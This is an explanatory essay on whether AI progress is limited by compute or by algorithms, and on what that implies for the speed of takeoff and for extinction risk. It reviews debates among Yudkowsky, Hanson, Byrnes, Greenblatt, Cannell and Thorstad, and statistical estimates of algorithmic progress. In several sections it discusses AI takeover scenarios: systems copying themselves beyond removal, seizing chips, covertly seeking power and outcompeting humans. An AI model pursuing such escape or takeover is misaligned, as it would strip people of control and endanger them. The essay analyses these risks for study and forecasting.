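# Is AI progress limited by compute or by algorithms, and what does the answer imply for extinction risk?

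## What it means for progress to be limited by compute or by algorithms

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2010. Over the same period, developers have started using far more computing power, which researchers call "compute", and have found better methods, or "algorithms", for turning it into ability. People still disagree about which has mattered more, and about whether new methods alone could make AI much better in a short time or whether that would require more chips. This matters for extinction risk because the speed of AI progress may affect how much time people have to notice and correct a problem.

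The systems in question are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer uses examples to adjust the parameters until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as three drivers of progress at the frontier. Much of the literature counts better data as an algorithmic improvement, which leaves compute and algorithms.

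### Training, experiments and inference

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so it would need some 16,000 years to do the same training.

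Experimental compute is the computing power that developers use to try out ideas. Before a company commits to a large training run, it tests the recipe on smaller ones, which engineers call "derisking runs". Together, these can use much more compute than the run they prepare for. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from) and similar work. This estimate covers one company in one year, but Epoch AI also finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Most experiments are small training runs, so experimental compute differs from training compute mainly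 in its purpose.

Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model, for instance to plan a trip. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. An AI system doing research also uses inference compute, while the tests it proposes use experimental compute.

Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the parameters to any number of machines without training again, but every use of every copy takes further compute, called inference compute. Training and inference compute are partly interchangeable. A chess program plays better if it searches longer, and a language model often answers better if it works through intermediate steps first. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that increasing inference compute tenfold to a hundredfold is worth about as much as increasing training compute tenfold,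 and that this substitution stops working after a few factors of ten. The underlying estimate dates from 2023, before the first reasoning models (systems that developers train to work through a problem before answering), so the limit may have changed since.

### What counts as an algorithmic improvement

An algorithmic improvement is a change in method that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute. The standard example is the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, to the transformer, which can process all the words at once and weigh how much each matters to the others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses "algorithm" to cover both changes of architecture like this one and smaller choices: the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, the schedule for how fast it adjusts them, and the split of a compute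 budget between a bigger model and more data. Filtering bad text out of the training data can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability.

We can sometimes see the effects of algorithmic progress without knowing the methods behind it. OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Bengio and colleagues note, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

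### Effective compute

To compare the two inputs, researchers put them on one scale:

E = A × C

C is physical compute. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a baseline method, which has A = 1. E is effective compute, the amount of compute the baseline method would have needed to get the same result. If A is 4, a run that uses 100 units of physical compute has an effective compute of 400 units. Hernandez and Brown made early use of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which combined growth in compute and efficiency in a single graph.

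Researchers get the value of A by comparing training curves. Suppose they train models of four sizes with an old method and two newer ones, P and S, and give every model the same test. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training compute (units) | Score, old method | Score, method P | Score, method S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 200 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| 400 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
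| 800 | 65 | 75 | 85 |

Method P's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute P needs to reach it. The old method reaches a score of 60 with 400 units of compute and P reaches it with 100, so the gain is 4. At a score of 65, the old method needs 800 units and P needs 200, so the gain is again 4. On a graph where each step along the horizontal axis doubles the compute, P's curve is the old curve moved two steps to the left.

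Method S has a steeper curve, so its gain depends on the score at which it is measured. At a score of 55 the gain is 200 divided by 100, or 2, and at 65 it is 800 divided by 200, or 4. Researchers call such a gain scale-dependent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore writes the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For method S, f(200) = 2 and f(800) = 4. A single number for A cannot capture this variation, which *GATE* lists as a limitation of its own use of effective compute.

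Any figure for effective compute depends on the measure of performance, and a different test may give a different gain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of compute as a yardstick for regulation, points out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the chosen measure does. The figure can also omit compute used to train other models. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating the outputs of a bigger one. Epoch AI, in a newsletter post on software progress, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of thirty to forty times, but it leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first, and copying BERT does not produce a better model.

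A new training method gets more out of every chip already in the data centre as soon as the owner adopts it, while a new chip design helps only the people who buy the new chips. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly growth of the world's effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that each factor is uncertain and the product even more so.

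### How fast training compute is growing

Physical compute is easier to measure than algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×). At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen roughly 10,000-fold over the period. Bengio and colleagues also use 5× a year, while Genewein and colleagues give about 4× for the largest runs of the last decade. In a longer series starting in 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4× a year and attributes most of it to higher spending.

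Developers get this growth by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Better chips account for a modest part of it. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has climbed 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training, but argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and that, on current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

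Training compute has also grown less smoothly than a yearly rate suggests. OpenAI had raised it about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but did not do so with GPT-5. Epoch AI interprets this as a pause, since companies kept building data centres while their training runs grew more slowly. Money for compute is available for now. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Chip supply is growing more slowly, with the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising 2.5× a year. The leading companies have outpaced growth in the world's total computing power by taking a larger share of it. Once that share is large, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production.

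### Three claims called "compute-bound"

People who call AI progress "compute-bound" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The accounting claim is that most of the gains so far came from more training compute. Because E is a product, we compare the inputs by their logarithms, or how many factors of ten each contributed. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× and physical compute supplies about 59% of the growth. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter post, physical compute's share falls to about 41%. Although this is the most straightforward of the three claims, whether it is true depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which nobody has measured well.

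The scale claim is that the large gains from known algorithms appear only in large training runs. With method S, for example, a developer with 100 units of compute gets a gain of 2 and would have to buy more chips to get a gain of 4. If many real improvements work this way, it also becomes harder to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of compute. Suppose the developer goes from 100 units to 400 while using method S throughout. Physical compute rises fourfold, and so does the gain over the old method, from 2 to 8. A statistician who compares the models afterwards may record the increase in that gain as algorithmic progress, although nobody invented anything in between.

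The discovery claim is that finding new algorithms takes a great deal of experimental compute. One reason to believe it is that ideas often fail when developers scale them up. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and a researcher who can run only small tests cannot tell which ones. The discovery claim and the scale claim could each be true without the other. Researchers might find method S with little compute, by noticing on tiny models that its curve is steeper, while an improvement that helps equally at every size might take ten thousand failed experiments to find.

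The accounting claim can be true while the discovery claim is false. Suppose that over some years, a field's physical compute rises 1,000-fold and its algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold. Compute has supplied three of the four factors of ten, so the accounting claim is true. But if the researchers made all their algorithmic discoveries on a single small machine that stood idle most of the week, they were short of ideas rather than compute, and the discovery claim is false. If the supply of chips stopped growing and the number of good researchers doubled, algorithmic efficiency would keep rising, probably faster than before.

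The opposite case is also coherent. Suppose training runs stay the same size while algorithmic efficiency rises 10,000-fold, and each improvement requires a month of experiments on an entire data centre. All the growth in E then comes from algorithms, but research would stall without the data centre.

An input's share of past growth depends on how much of it people added, but whether it limits future growth depends on what would happen if it stopped increasing while the other inputs kept growing. Compute may account for much of past growth simply because people could buy it faster than they could train good researchers. A field is "algorithm-bound" when it already has enough physical compute and needs a better method to progress. This could be true of a field today even if nearly all of its gains over the past decade came from hardware.

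### Takeoff, takeover and extinction

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Guesses about how long it would last range from days to decades, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement.

Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. It is narrower than two risks that people often discuss alongside it, loss of control and takeover. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Takeover, which is more specific, means that AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs against people's will. A system that copies itself across the internet and that nobody can remove would be out of control without having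 taken over anything.

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think loss of control could end in extinction, while others find the whole scenario implausible. Extinction is the most severe outcome they consider, but people might also survive a takeover with no say in what happens next. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if people used AI to build a weapon that killed everyone.

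Someone who thinks an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and a 30% chance of killing everyone if it does, should estimate the extinction risk from takeover at 3%, and then add the risk from other routes. A new argument about the speed of takeoff might lead them to revise the 10% a good deal but not the 30%.

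## How the limit on progress is said to affect extinction risk

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) ask what would happen just after someone built the first human-level AI. Their answer depends on what had been limiting progress until then. They start from an argument that several well-known AI researchers had made: computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, someone will then write human-level software within about twenty years, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the second step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it.

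Sandberg took that criticism seriously in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk on the same argument. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but he found the link between hardware and progress weak in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable rise in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights that have to come one after another, so that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not do what 1,000 people do in ten years.

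If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such AI will use about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left over to run more copies, and further improvement will have to wait for more chips. If software is the last obstacle, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea, and by the time they find it, there will be far more computing power than the AI needs. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Developers could immediately use it to run many copies of the AI, or faster or bigger versions, and these could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an ever faster rate.

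Someone who expects slow progress in software should therefore expect human-level AI to arrive late and then change the world abruptly. Sandberg thought an abrupt change would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and the large gains from building it first would tempt them to neglect safety.

### A thousand copies on the first day

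Suppose one copy of a human-level AI needs one unit of compute to run. If researchers discover how to build it when they have only one unit, and their supply doubles every year, they will need ten years to reach a thousand copies. In that time, people could watch a few copies at work and fix what goes wrong. If researchers already have a thousand units when they make the discovery, they can run a thousand copies on the first day, and people lose those ten years.

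Shulman and Sandberg's compute-bound case is less gentle than they thought, because training a modern AI model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand machines for a hundred days, and each copy runs on one machine. On day 101, the developer can run a thousand copies on the same machines, even though hardware was the limit all along. Those copies would make a large research staff, but each would be only as able as the first. If greater ability takes a bigger training run, the developer still needs more machines.

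### The argument in steps

The reasoning from scarce hardware to a lower risk of extinction goes like this:

1. A large gain in AI ability requires a lot of additional hardware, which is scarce.
2. The supply of hardware grows slowly, and outsiders can see it growing.
3. So no AI system jumps far ahead of all the others.
4. So people have time to notice failures, correct them and respond.
5. So AI is less likely to cause human extinction.

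Statements 1 and 2 are premises, and the other three are inferences. Hardware could reduce the risk through four channels. All four require premise 1, but their other requirements differ.

| Channel | How it would reduce the risk | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ability cannot rise much faster than the supply of chips | Gains need new hardware (1), and hardware grows slowly (2) |
| Warning | Weaker systems come first and show people what goes wrong | Gains need new hardware (1), so ability rises in small steps (3) |
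| Number of actors | Only a few organisations can build a dangerous system | The necessary hardware is scarce (1) |
| Visibility | Outsiders can see who is preparing to build one | Dangerous systems need large facilities (1), which are hard to hide (2) |

If somebody finds a way to build a very capable AI on a few ordinary computers, neither slow growth in the world's supply of chips nor government monitoring of large data centres would stop them from building it.

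Premise 2 is better supported, since researchers have measured the growth of hardware, but whether that growth counts as "slowly" depends on the length of the takeoff. Training compute for frontier models has grown about 5× a year, or roughly 3% a week. That rate is a reason to doubt that an AI will transform itself over a weekend. Over two years, however, compute would grow 25×, so slow hardware growth is a much weaker objection to a takeoff that lasts that long.

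Even if both premises are true, statement 3 does not follow without further assumptions. A developer may already own the hardware it needs for a jump. A company that uses most of its research compute for experiments and similar work, as OpenAI did in 2024, could move it into one enormous run without constructing a new building that outsiders would see. One company might also own most of the world's chips and get far ahead of everyone else without any sudden growth. Scarcity limits the number of developers, which makes them easier to watch, but it also makes it easier for one of them to build a long lead.

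Better software could also speed up AI progress. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that sceptics tend to ask how fast AI systems could build better chips, but the systems might instead find better architectures and training methods for existing chips. These gains would not have to wait for new chips to be made. Premise 1 therefore has to cover new methods as well as larger training runs using existing ones, and most of the disagreement is about this point.

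### One discovery and very little hardware

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, debated this question on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might build an AI that improved its own software and went from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or even days, a scenario nicknamed "foom". He argued that a few changes to a mind can matter enormously, because human brains are much like chimpanzee brains in design but only humans have built a civilisation. Hanson expected AI to improve as most technologies do, through many small innovations that firms copy and buy from one another, so that no single project could outgrow the rest of the world.

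Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed many of the same questions in 2021. Christiano expects the world economy to double within four years before it first doubles within one year, which means AI would visibly transform the world well before the fastest growth began.

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended a position close to Yudkowsky's. He does not think language models will ever become superintelligent, meaning able to work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, whatever developers add to them. He guesses that more than 95% of researchers in AI safety and governance hold the view he was arguing against, that language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. One of his tests is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.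 He argues that because people can do this, some learning algorithm can, and he concludes that language models use the wrong one.

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for a whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does, so he thinks nobody has found the core yet.

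Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He expects the training to take about a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. If so, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the method was known. This would eliminate the safety benefit of having few actors and most of the benefit of visibility.

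Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps thirty person-years or less. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate what people have written, but he thinks this also limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding without that head start, and he thinks any system that could do so could go well beyond it with little extra work. He compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of effort, but making it far better than any human takes little more.

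Byrnes estimates that AI would take at most two years to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, and he does not rule out that this could happen in a single training run. Unlike Yudkowsky, he does not assume that the AI must improve itself. Human researchers would do the decisive work, and self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

The small hardware requirement also affects whether people would survive a takeover. People who doubt that AI would kill everyone often argue that it would need people to run its power stations and chip factories. But if a human-level mind needs only one graphics card, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such minds, and Byrnes thinks they could manage without us after very little preparation. If he is right, a takeover is more likely to happen and more likely to kill everyone.

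Much of this depends on how far we can reason from the brain. The brain proves that a physical system can learn to do everything people do on very little power. Byrnes would agree that this does not show researchers are close to finding out how. We also can infer little from the brain about the hardware that their first crude imitation would need. One commenter pointed out that several architectures quite different from the transformer now match it without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replied that these architectures might all share the limits of the same general approach. Comparing them cannot settle the question, because nobody has yet tested the algorithm that Byrnes has in mind.

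### Whether the first version would need a large cluster

In his reply to Byrnes, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt mainly argues that people usually get a bad version of a technology before a good one. Early attempts at a brain-like algorithm would waste compute, so the people with the most compute could get one working first. If an early version needed a thousand times as much compute as an efficient one, a large company could run it but nobody could run it in a basement. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The world would then have some warning, and the leading developer would be an organisation that governments already knew about.

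He also disputes that a simple core would mean quick development. A thirty-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get from the first ideas to current systems. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, even if the brain does not learn that way. This would give them useful but less capable systems earlier and make the rise in ability more gradual.

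Greenblatt disagrees about AlphaZero too. He estimates from the training record of a closely related program that each tenfold increase in compute improved its play by about two to four standard deviations of human skill (a standard deviation measures how far players typically are from the average). At that rate, going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. If training compute grows 5× a year, that takes between two and three and a half years. But a developer who had been testing a new method on a small part of a large data centre could give it 300 times as much compute without buying more hardware. Greenblatt concedes that progress would be faster if the clusters built for language models still existed when the new method arrived.

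He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He thinks a less extreme jump is more likely, giving roughly 10% to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one at some point before extreme superintelligence. So he does not think that the need for compute rules out large jumps.

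Byrnes accepts that weak versions of a new kind of AI will come first, but he doubts they will get much attention. Language models can already do so much that he thinks the new AI will seem unimpressive until it does something they cannot, and by then it will be nearly finished. He also doubts that adding imitation would help. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means. Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would interfere with her learning. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from imitation, and that developers only need some way to benefit from human data, whether or not the brain learns the same way.

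Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion program. He compared the future paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt argued that this analogy fits his own view better. The older Go programs were already fairly strong, so by analogy language models should automate a good deal of human work before the new paradigm beats the best humans. The new paradigm would reach that level over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

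A further objection was that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many separate innovations, perhaps twenty. Researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre or very expensive human-level AI, and then need years to find the rest. Another commenter replied that copying the brain may be like copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine in useful stages, but someone who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's claim depends on AI research going the same way, and neither the small genome nor the uniform cortex shows that it will.

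Greenblatt's gradual path, from a wasteful version to an efficient one, requires a long series of improvements that together raise efficiency by several factors of ten. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that language models mostly have not had such a series, though many people think they have. He credits changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer and the right settings for training it, with less than a tenfold gain. He concludes that when people try something new in machine learning, they quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. A new paradigm would then mature fast, even faster than language models did, because small experiments would be enough to test it.

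He calls this weak evidence and says he has no experience training language models. His reading of the history can also support the opposite conclusion. If better algorithms have contributed so little since the transformer, most of the progress in language models came from hardware and data, which gives people who expect language models to remain the dominant method a reason to expect no sudden jump. The history of language models is relevant to premise 1 only while developers keep building them.

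### What the brain's efficiency implies

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics chips and deep learning, also reasons from the brain but thinks foom is unlikely. He published two essays on this in April 2023. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argues that Yudkowsky's scenario works only if the brain is far from the best that anyone could build. In that case, an AI slightly smarter than us could find improvements of many orders of magnitude and far surpass us. If the brain is close to the limit, the AI would find little to improve.

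The hardware part of the argument concerns energy. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is around half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second (signals passing between nerve cells) on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt for each operation. He says that is too little for a conventional computer to work reliably, because each operation requires reading a stored value, multiplying and writing a result. "Reversible" computers could in theory use less energy, but he expects them to be enormous, slow or fragile. At least one reader published a long reply disputing how close the brain comes to the limit.

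Cannell thinks there is unlikely to be a radically better software design for intelligence left to find. In his view, evolution searched widely for ways to build intelligence and kept finding similar ones, and deep learning researchers then rediscovered the same solution, which is to train large neural networks on a lot of experience.

The remaining option is to acquire more chips, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* Cannell estimates how much training that would allow. He estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a day. He put the training of a human-level AI at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and assumed that each further level would take ten times as much as the last. If human-level training takes 10²⁶ FLOP, an AI that seized all these chips could not quite train its successor within a week.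 If it takes 10²⁴, the AI might climb three levels in that time. Cannell thought it unlikely that an AI could get hold of so many chips, or train efficiently on machines scattered around the world.

This is the most exact version of the compute-bound case, but its numbers are out of date. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of AI chips are growing 2.5× a year. If the world's stock of these chips has since grown at the same rate, it is now about sixteen times larger and could perform over 10²⁷ FLOP a day. Even if human-level AI requires 10²⁶ FLOP, the first successor would then take less than a day and the second about another week. Cannell expected growth to loosen his limit, though he added that each year without foom also gives people better AI of their own and makes them harder to overpower.

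Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essays appeared, objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Energy efficiency determines how much thinking an AI can do per watt, but an AI can use many more watts than a person. Another critic had argued similarly that a bird may need less energy per mile than a jet, although the jet is faster and carries more people. Cannell answered that a large power station could supply about a million chips, but that such a data centre would cost over $100 billion and Nvidia could not make enough chips to fill it at the time. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of the resulting model could disempower humanity. He also conceded that energy would tightly limit only superintelligence, not early human-level AI. His case therefore depends much more on the supply of chips and the lack of better algorithms than on thermodynamics.

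Other commenters asked why the same reasoning would not show that humans could never have outstripped chimpanzees. Cannell answered that a human brain is a somewhat enlarged primate brain with a longer training period, and that the main change came from language, which let people pass on what they had learned. He thinks a species can make that transition only once, so AI will not repeat it. Another reader noted that Einstein's brain ran on about the same power as anyone else's, which suggests that better "software" can matter a lot on fixed hardware. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates the differences between scientists, and that if brains could be made ten times better than the best ones known, history should contain an example.

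Some readers who doubted that an intelligence explosion could happen within days still expected software to become ten to a thousand times better within six to twelve months, once AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Cannell agreed with much of one such account, though he thought large training runs would remain important. His calculation makes an explosion within days look difficult, but it is much less relevant to one that lasts a year.

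Cannell and Byrnes both think that the brain uses a general learning algorithm and that human intelligence did not need many special tricks. Cannell believes that deep learning has already found this algorithm, so the remaining step is to buy enough compute. Byrnes believes that nobody has found it, and that it will need far less compute than Cannell's lowest estimate. An experiment in which a new algorithm learned much more than a language model from the same small amount of compute would support Byrnes. Cannell predicted that human-level AI would take about as much training compute as GPT-4, which he put at around 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about fifty times that amount. But people disagree about which systems count as human-level, so it is hard to judge how accurate his prediction was.

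### Other reasons to expect slow progress

Even if premise 1 is false, AI may not improve suddenly, because something other than hardware could hold it back. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case of this kind. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A 2022 version of the paper called the growth assumptions behind this claim "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported", a weaker charge that puts the burden of proof on those who make the claim.

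Thorstad thinks that people who predict extraordinary growth over a long period carry a heavy burden of proof, because such growth usually stops. One reason he gives is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort enough to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

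Bottlenecks are another reason. If an AI made nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and any of them could be the slow part. Physics also limits chips, whose transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These points support premises 1 and 2, but the decline in research productivity would slow an AI down even if it had all the hardware it needed.

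Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in performance. How strongly this supports his argument depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. We can't determine from chess ratings which of these scales resembles the power to take over the world.

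The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom had tried to supply the missing argument. Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and gave the example of Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as the effort going into AI design divided by the difficulty of making further improvements. Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's examples of easy improvement plausible, such as training on more text, but sees no reason why such improvements should continue long enough to produce a superintelligence.

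Thorstad's critique is strong against arguments that need a long series of self-improvements, each of which must succeed. It is weaker against Byrnes, who also uses Bostrom's fraction but expects one very difficult discovery followed by a short period in which improvement is easy. Diminishing returns could hold over the whole history of AI and still allow such a period, and Thorstad concedes that they may not be a severe threat to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He also sets a high target for self-improvement, since some writers he discusses imagine machines a hundred to a thousand times more intelligent than a human. An AI might be able to do enormous harm well before reaching that level, particularly if it could run a hundred thousand copies of itself.

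### From more time to a lower risk

Even if the sceptics are right that no system will jump far ahead of the others, concluding that people will have time to correct failures (statement 4) requires further assumptions. One is that the systems do not share the same fault. Leading developers use similar methods and data, so their systems could share one, and then they would not keep each other in check. Early failures also have to be visible. People can learn from a weak system that misbehaves openly, but they learn little about the successors of a system that behaves well because it cannot yet gain anything by misbehaving. Finally, people have to act on what they learn, even when the system is making money. Judging whether they will requires evidence about institutions, not measurements of compute.

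Critics and defenders of Yudkowsky's view disagree about how much practice with weaker systems would help. The critics think that without foom there may never be a single system on which everything depends. Control would pass to AI gradually, through many versions, and people could fix each one after seeing what was wrong with the last. The defenders answer that however slow progress is, some AI will eventually be the first that can take over if it wants to, and no earlier failure will have fully tested that situation. They think slower progress would give people more practice, but people would still have to succeed on the first attempt.

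The last inference is that more time to respond lowers the risk of extinction (statement 5). This is reasonable if everything else stays the same, since more time to repair a dangerous system should not make it more dangerous. But other things may change, and a slower takeoff does not stop someone from using an existing model to build a weapon. Cannell, who thinks foom unlikely, still expects AI that seeks power to do so covertly. If AI does cause our extinction, he thinks it will probably do so slowly, by outcompeting people economically until they can no longer afford what they need to live.

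## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress

The claim that large gains in AI need more hardware is easier to believe if most past gains came from hardware. Researchers have tried to check whether they did by using public records of models. They collect each model's test results, release date and training compute, estimate how much of the improvement compute can explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Overestimating the effect of compute therefore leads them to underestimate the effect of algorithms, and vice versa.

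Hernandez and Brown avoided part of this problem in 2020 by keeping performance fixed. They rebuilt well-known later image classifiers and measured how much training compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The comparison is clean, but it covers one task and a level of performance that was seven years old by the end. It can't show how much compute AlexNet's design would have needed to match the best classifiers of 2019.

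### A regression on language models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used statistics to track many levels of performance at once. They gathered results for over 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The results run from 2012 to 2023 and measure how well each model predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and a second standard collection. Researchers call the prediction error the "loss".

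They began with a scaling law, an equation for how the loss falls as developers add parameters or training text:

L = L₀ + p/N^α + q/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Of these, α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

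An equation like this describes one fixed method. To allow methods to improve, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year:

effective N = N × e^(gt)

effective D = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are rates of improvement. If h is 0.69, the amount of text a model needs for the same result halves every year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods make effective compute grow at the rate g + h, on top of any growth in physical compute. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

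In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of just under 3× a year. Using updated data, Epoch AI reports a wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year. The 8.4-month estimate is close to an earlier one for images. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applied the same method to a hundred computer-vision models and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months.

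Extending the language-model trend across 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000×. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounted for six of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, or 58%. But the 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison between models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×, probably because nobody in the early years trained a language model with enormous amounts of compute.

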